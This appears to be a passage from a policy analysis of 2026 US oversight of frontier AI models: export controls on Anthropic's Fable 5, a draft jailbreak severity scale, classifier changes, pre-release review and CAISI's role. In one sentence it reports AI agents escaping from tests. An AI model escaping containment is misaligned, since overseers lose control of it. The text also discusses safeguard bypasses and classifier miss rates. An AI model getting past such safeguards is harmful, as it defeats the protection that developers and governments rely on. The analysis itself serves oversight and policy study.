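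On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. In a notice quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the decision on his officials' "evaluation of the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means that a product reaches someone the controls are meant to exclude. According to DW, Reuters saw a letter from Lutnick listing promises by Anthropic, the first of which was to detect and address security risks proactively. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the promises as given in exchange for the withdrawal.

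Anthropic and CAISI tested how well the classifiers blocked dangerous requests, but the department had to decide whether the models still posed a risk of diversion, and no public rule specified a sufficient block rate. Sacks had said in June that the government wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had repaired the fault, which suggests that the new classifier mattered a great deal. But it is not publicly known whether it was a formal condition. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, noted that day that neither side had specified which changes to Fable 5 had secured its return.

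Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In effect he had re-approved the model, although it had not originally needed approval. Another developer in the same position could learn from this case whom to contact, but not what standard its model would have to meet.

### A scale for bypasses

Part of the dispute in June arose because there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a method it had drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores each bypass on four criteria.

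| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do the same | The bypass greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target and task |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

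The total determines the bypass's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, for example because no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

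Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have scored highly, because no other tool could find it. The same bypass would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. SecurityBrief UK observed that the same model behaviour can therefore receive different ratings at different times.

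If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would be rated CJS-0 on this scale. That is a reason for some suspicion, because Anthropic helped write the scale just after losing an argument about that bypass. Still, the first criterion is sensible, because blocking one model does little to stop attackers who can get the same help from another.

The shifting baseline can understate risk, though. If five developers each release a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, a bypass of any one of them adds nothing to what the other four offer. Each bypass therefore scores zero, even though the five releases together have made attackers more capable. A developer could also make its own bypasses look less severe by pointing to a competitor's weaker safeguards. The draft does not name anyone to resolve disagreements between a developer and a government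 over a score.

Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism. It has since used similar language in its September system card for Fable 5.1, which reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". It is unclear whether the Commerce Department or other developers have adopted the scale.

Anthropic also opened a channel for anyone to report a cybersecurity bypass of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises it for letting researchers publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and for letting them warn other developers. The programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

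### Promises to the government

Anthropic published four commitments alongside the new classifier. It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. When someone finds a significant bypass, it will quickly tell the government and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

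These commitments build on nearly two years of testing with the government. They have no published penalties, but a company that broke them could face restrictions on its models. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic has also asked for such rules. In its statement of 12 June, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

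Anthropic promised to share the new safeguards it builds after a significant bypass, and these will normally be stricter than the old ones. It also promised early access to new models. Neither promise clearly applies when Anthropic relaxes a safeguard on a model already in use, although that kind of change is the most likely to let a dangerous request through.

### The biology update of August

Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards five weeks after the model's return. At launch, they had blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company preferred this to holding the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. By August, blocked questions went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model with less biological ability.

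Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's own tests, biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. Fable 5 still refuses to help with professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Patients, students and doctors gained a good deal from the update. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research that could serve harmful ends. It gives no figure for the dangerous requests that the classifier missed before or after the change. It also mentions no test by CAISI or another public body, and does not name the outside experts or say whether they tried to defeat the classifier.

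A fall in the number of blocked requests does not show whether a classifier has become more accurate or just more lenient. For example, if Fable 5 received 100,000 biology requests, 100 of them dangerous, a fall could mean that the classifier was blocking fewer harmless requests or that it was missing more of the dangerous ones.

| | Old classifier | New classifier, if more accurate | New classifier, if more lenient |
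|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 90,000 | 13,416 | 13,455 |
| Dangerous requests blocked | 99 | 99 | 60 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Fall in all blocked requests | | 85% | 85% |

Both new classifiers would produce the same headline, but the second misses 40 times as many dangerous requests. Anthropic may well have measured this and kept the result private. Attackers could use a published miss rate to estimate how many attempts they are likely to need, though a comparison with the old classifier would reveal much less.

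The missing figure matters because D could be large. Anthropic writes that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help towards a biological weapon, and that misuse could be catastrophic. Users complain about false positives, as they did in June, but not about missed dangerous requests, so the pressure on the company after launch is mostly to reduce false positives.

Outside rules added little, because the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, leaves it to the company to judge first whether such a change needs a new risk assessment.

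### Fable 5.1 and the cybersecurity classifier

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with new weights and new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions in each session. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’*, the 60 percent refers to false positives. A fall in false positives means that fewer harmless requests are blocked, whereas a fall in interventions could also include dangerous requests that now get through.

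The cybersecurity change may not have loosened the safeguards in every respect. The blog post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, which reviews the new system card, says that Anthropic widened the safety margin because the model had become better at hacking. A classifier with a wider margin can still produce fewer false positives if it separates harmful requests from harmless ones more precisely. According to the system card, there are fewer false positives than Fable 5 had "at launch", but still more than Opus 5 has. This comparison doesn't show how far Anthropic has reversed the increase in false positives caused by the classifier from the June dispute, because that classifier did not exist at launch.

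Finding no critical bypass is weaker evidence than a measured miss rate, because it depends on how hard people looked and does not rule out less severe bypasses. It is also unclear who outside Anthropic, if anyone, tested the new cybersecurity classifier before release. Anthropic's commitment to give officials early access would apply if Fable 5.1 counts as a material advance in an area relevant to national security, which is another judgement that Anthropic makes first.

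## US federal review before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order (an instruction to federal agencies) inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary under the order. Later in June, however, OpenAI delayed the general release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at officials' request, and went ahead only after receiving what it called a green light. Critics say the United States now licenses AI models without a law authorizing it.

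### The order of 2 June

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures an AI model's ability to perform cyber tasks such as hacking. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

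Under the order, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe this as 30 days before public release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order expects a limited release to those partners before a broad one. It sets no limit on how long that stage lasts, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

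BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump called off the first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

A model that is good at hacking is dangerous mainly because of weaknesses in other people's software. Early access lets banks, utilities and software companies use the model to find and repair those weaknesses before attackers get it. The FDA's review of a drug, by contrast, looks for faults in the drug itself. If a model can find 1,000 serious weaknesses and the trusted partners repair 20 a day, they will have repaired 260 after 13 days and 600 after 30. Waiting then reduces D, the harm that release could do, in the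 inequality p × c × D > h × T, even if reviewers find nothing wrong with the model. The gain is smaller if software owners are slow to install the repairs.

The order does not specify what happens if reviewers think a model is too dangerous. It sets no standard that a model must meet and gives nobody the power to block a release. One clause states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

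### Updates and safeguards

The order refers to models "under development" and "new AI models", and does not mention updates to a released model or changes to its safeguards. A retrained version probably counts as a new model, because it is under development until its release. A new safety classifier probably does not count, because the benchmark measures what a model can do, and a classifier only limits what users can get from it.

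The order could therefore have covered Fable 5.1, which had new weights, if that model was capable enough. Anthropic's August change to Fable 5's biology classifier fell outside the order because Fable 5 was already in use and the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

CAISI's agreements with developers fill part of this gap. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, says the agreements allow testing both before and after release. It mentions no duty to tell CAISI when a released model changes. It also says developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing such a model shows what an attacker could do after getting past every safeguard, but the result would not change if the developer loosened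 a classifier.

### GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The framework for such reviews did not exist yet.

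OpenAI began a limited preview the next day with about 20 customers, whom it did not name. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the administration approved these customers, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were taking part. The company objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from the public, businesses and people defending computer systems.

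OpenAI also gave its own reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. It said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold but might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. This concern probably did not decide the matter, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch until the government made its request.

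On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) describes weeks of discussions with Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent. If officials asked for the changes Altman mentioned, they influenced the product as well as its release date. The public does not know what standard GPT-5.6 had to meet.

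### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline. The Next Web reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but not public. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended meetings about the framework and spoke to reporters. The main source is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

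| Question | What the framework reportedly says |
|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either |
| Does it cover open-weight models? | No, and it says it does not restrict them after release |
| How must people protect a model during review? | Store it in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it |
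| Who reviews the model? | Officials from various parts of the administration, not a single office |
| Must companies report incidents publicly? | It contains no process for this |

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the results more relevant, because the government tests nearly the same model that customers will use, but it leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem.

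The companies have had trouble learning the rules. At a meeting in early August, the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). A month later, sources said it was still unclear how a company should approach the government and who would have access to its model. Companies that were not invited to the meeting know even less. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but smaller developers were unhappy.

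It makes sense to keep the benchmark's questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them deliberately and avoid the "covered" label. But publishing the procedure, including who reviews a model, how long they have and how a company can object, would not help anyone cheat.

Excluding open-weight models is also hard to justify on safety grounds. Review before release matters more for open models because their developers cannot recall downloaded copies. The likely defence, that American rules would not bind the Chinese developers of many leading open models, does not explain why American open models should be exempt. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one lobbyist said the framework was never going to be "the right tool" for the Chinese models.

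Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Altman volunteered in September that OpenAI had submitted its model Astra for review, and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

### The September accord

On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests, Trump signed a further White House agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

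An auditor who reports to the board could catch a weakened safeguard that no government tester sees. But the government might not find out, and the company could dismiss an auditor it disliked.

Trump's new AI task force used firmer language on 9 October, saying developers must report security incidents involving their models (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). It is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report one. A month earlier, Axios noted that Congress had passed no law on what counts as an incident or who should investigate it.

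### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is "voluntary" in name only. It accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but says the president now decides what standards the leading models must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use them. It considers the export controls on Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, made a similar complaint about GPT-5.6, saying there was no law, no process and no oversight.

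The administration responds that participation is voluntary for developers. It also argues that speed matters for security. Under the order, the best technology should be "deployed rapidly" against threats. Congress has passed no law for reviewing frontier models, and passing one could take years, during which developers would release several more generations of models.

The Center calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order's clause on licensing. They do contradict the policy the clause seemed to imply, but they are less at odds with its wording, which is only that nothing in that section of the order authorises a licensing requirement. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department relied on those powers against Anthropic.

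A better test of whether the system is voluntary is what the companies could have refused.

| What officials wanted | Legal penalty for refusing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Criminal and civil penalties | Anthropic switched both models off |
| OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners | None known | OpenAI objected but complied |
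| Developers to submit models under the framework | None in the order | OpenAI submitted Astra |
| Six companies to sign the September accord | None known | All six signed |

Only Anthropic was under a legal duty, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that disagreed with officials. The order of 12 June had shown that the government could shut a model down within hours, so it would not have to make a threat. The inequality q × V > C from the section on ChatGPT and Grok applies here. Suppose a two-week limited preview costs OpenAI $50 million (C) and a forced shutdown would cost it $500 million (V). A company that cares only about money will comply if it thinks the chance of a shutdown (q) is above 10 percent.

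Levi and colleagues point out that the order has no penalty for companies that stay out, but that those companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI wanted to release the model, officials asked it to wait, and it waited until they agreed. There is less evidence of a general licensing system. No leading developer is known to have refused a review, so nobody knows whether the government would punish a refusal. Companies with less advanced models also appear to fall outside the framework.

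In some ways a developer has less protection than it would under a licensing law. A drug company ordered to change a label can appeal, and the FDA has to meet deadlines. OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no formal decision to appeal. The June order also, by its terms, creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if a review took 60 days instead of 30.

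Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model, or delaying a company when his family has invested in its competitor. The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so outsiders have some reason to want the administration's decisions explained.

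### Who does the testing

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, about one-eighth that of Britain's AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times the size.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and CAISI still had no permanent director in November. By October it had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

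Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, but says they had only a peripheral part in the decisions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. This seems to conflict with the July testimony of Kessler, the export-control chief, who pointed to CAISI when Congress asked about the risk evaluation. Both accounts could be accurate if CAISI tested the models and senior officials then paid little attention to the results.

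In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, so outsiders cannot check them. Transformer notes that the safety documents for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence that CAISI found less, because the developers wrote those documents and CAISI's findings may have been classified.

Control over testing has been moving towards the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The two men's offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report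 informally to a White House office. Trump has also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy across the government.

A White House official said the move would bring CAISI's leaders closer to the people who make decisions about AI. If so, officials might pay more attention to test results than they apparently did in June, and CAISI might get more money. Critics fear that political appointees could suppress or soften findings that embarrass the administration or the industry. Publishing the results or letting other governments test the same models would reduce that danger.

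### British testing

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models.

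Anthropic had not given the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. OpenAI let the institute test Astra before release. It is unclear whether OpenAI had received the request by then, so this does not show that OpenAI refused it.

If each institute needs 30 days, testing in sequence takes 60 days, twice as long as testing at the same time, so a developer in a hurry may skip the British test. If each institute independently caught 40 percent of serious faults, the two together would catch 64 percent (1 − 0.6²). The real gain would be smaller, because testers who use similar methods tend to miss the same faults.

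On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. According to The Straits Times, developers can now give the British institute early access without going against the administration's wishes. Neither the request nor its reversal changed the law in either country.

### Proposals for a law

By August 2026, members of Congress had introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress calls early attempts to address some of these problems. The Center wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided that the government discloses its actions and the company can go to court. Under this proposal, Congress might also be able to overrule the decision.

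The hard part of such a law is deciding who may suspend a model, on what evidence, for how long and with what court review. Aviation authorities can ground aircraft first and take comments afterwards, which suits a danger that could cause harm within days. But a suspension with no end date gives officials great bargaining power, even when their evidence is weak. Congress could make suspensions lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended them. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend its order against Anthropic in court by 26 June. It withdrew the order on 30 June without having defended it in court.

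A court would have difficulty handling the evidence, because officials may not want to reveal how a bypass works and a company cannot easily answer evidence it has not seen. A judge could hear the details in private with lawyers who have security clearance. The law would also have to specify whether a developer needs the government's agreement to bring back a suspended model after modifying it. Without such a rule, a company could make a small change to the model and release it under a new name.

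### Should testing be compulsory?

Some developers want more government testing than the June order provides. Amodei wants the law to require government testing, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. In July, more than 1,000 AI company employees signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

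Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, and in September he rejected worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The main argument for his position is that delay would make the United States lose its lead over China, because an American law would not restrain Chinese developers. If a Chinese company releases an equally capable open model three months later, American review can postpone the danger by only those three months. That delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair their software.

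Compulsory testing could also favour the largest developers, which can withstand delays and already know the officials involved. The present arrangement has the same fault, since the White House chose which companies to invite. Under a published law, a small developer would at least know what it had to do.

Requiring tests would achieve little without enough people to run them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or a little over 20 a year since it began testing models in 2024. If five developers each changed a model or a safeguard once a month, and every change needed an evaluation, CAISI would have to do 60 a year. It would have to grow, work faster or skip some changes. Skipping changes that only tighten a safeguard would be fairly safe, but someone would first have to establish that a change did only that, and at present the developer makes that judgment.
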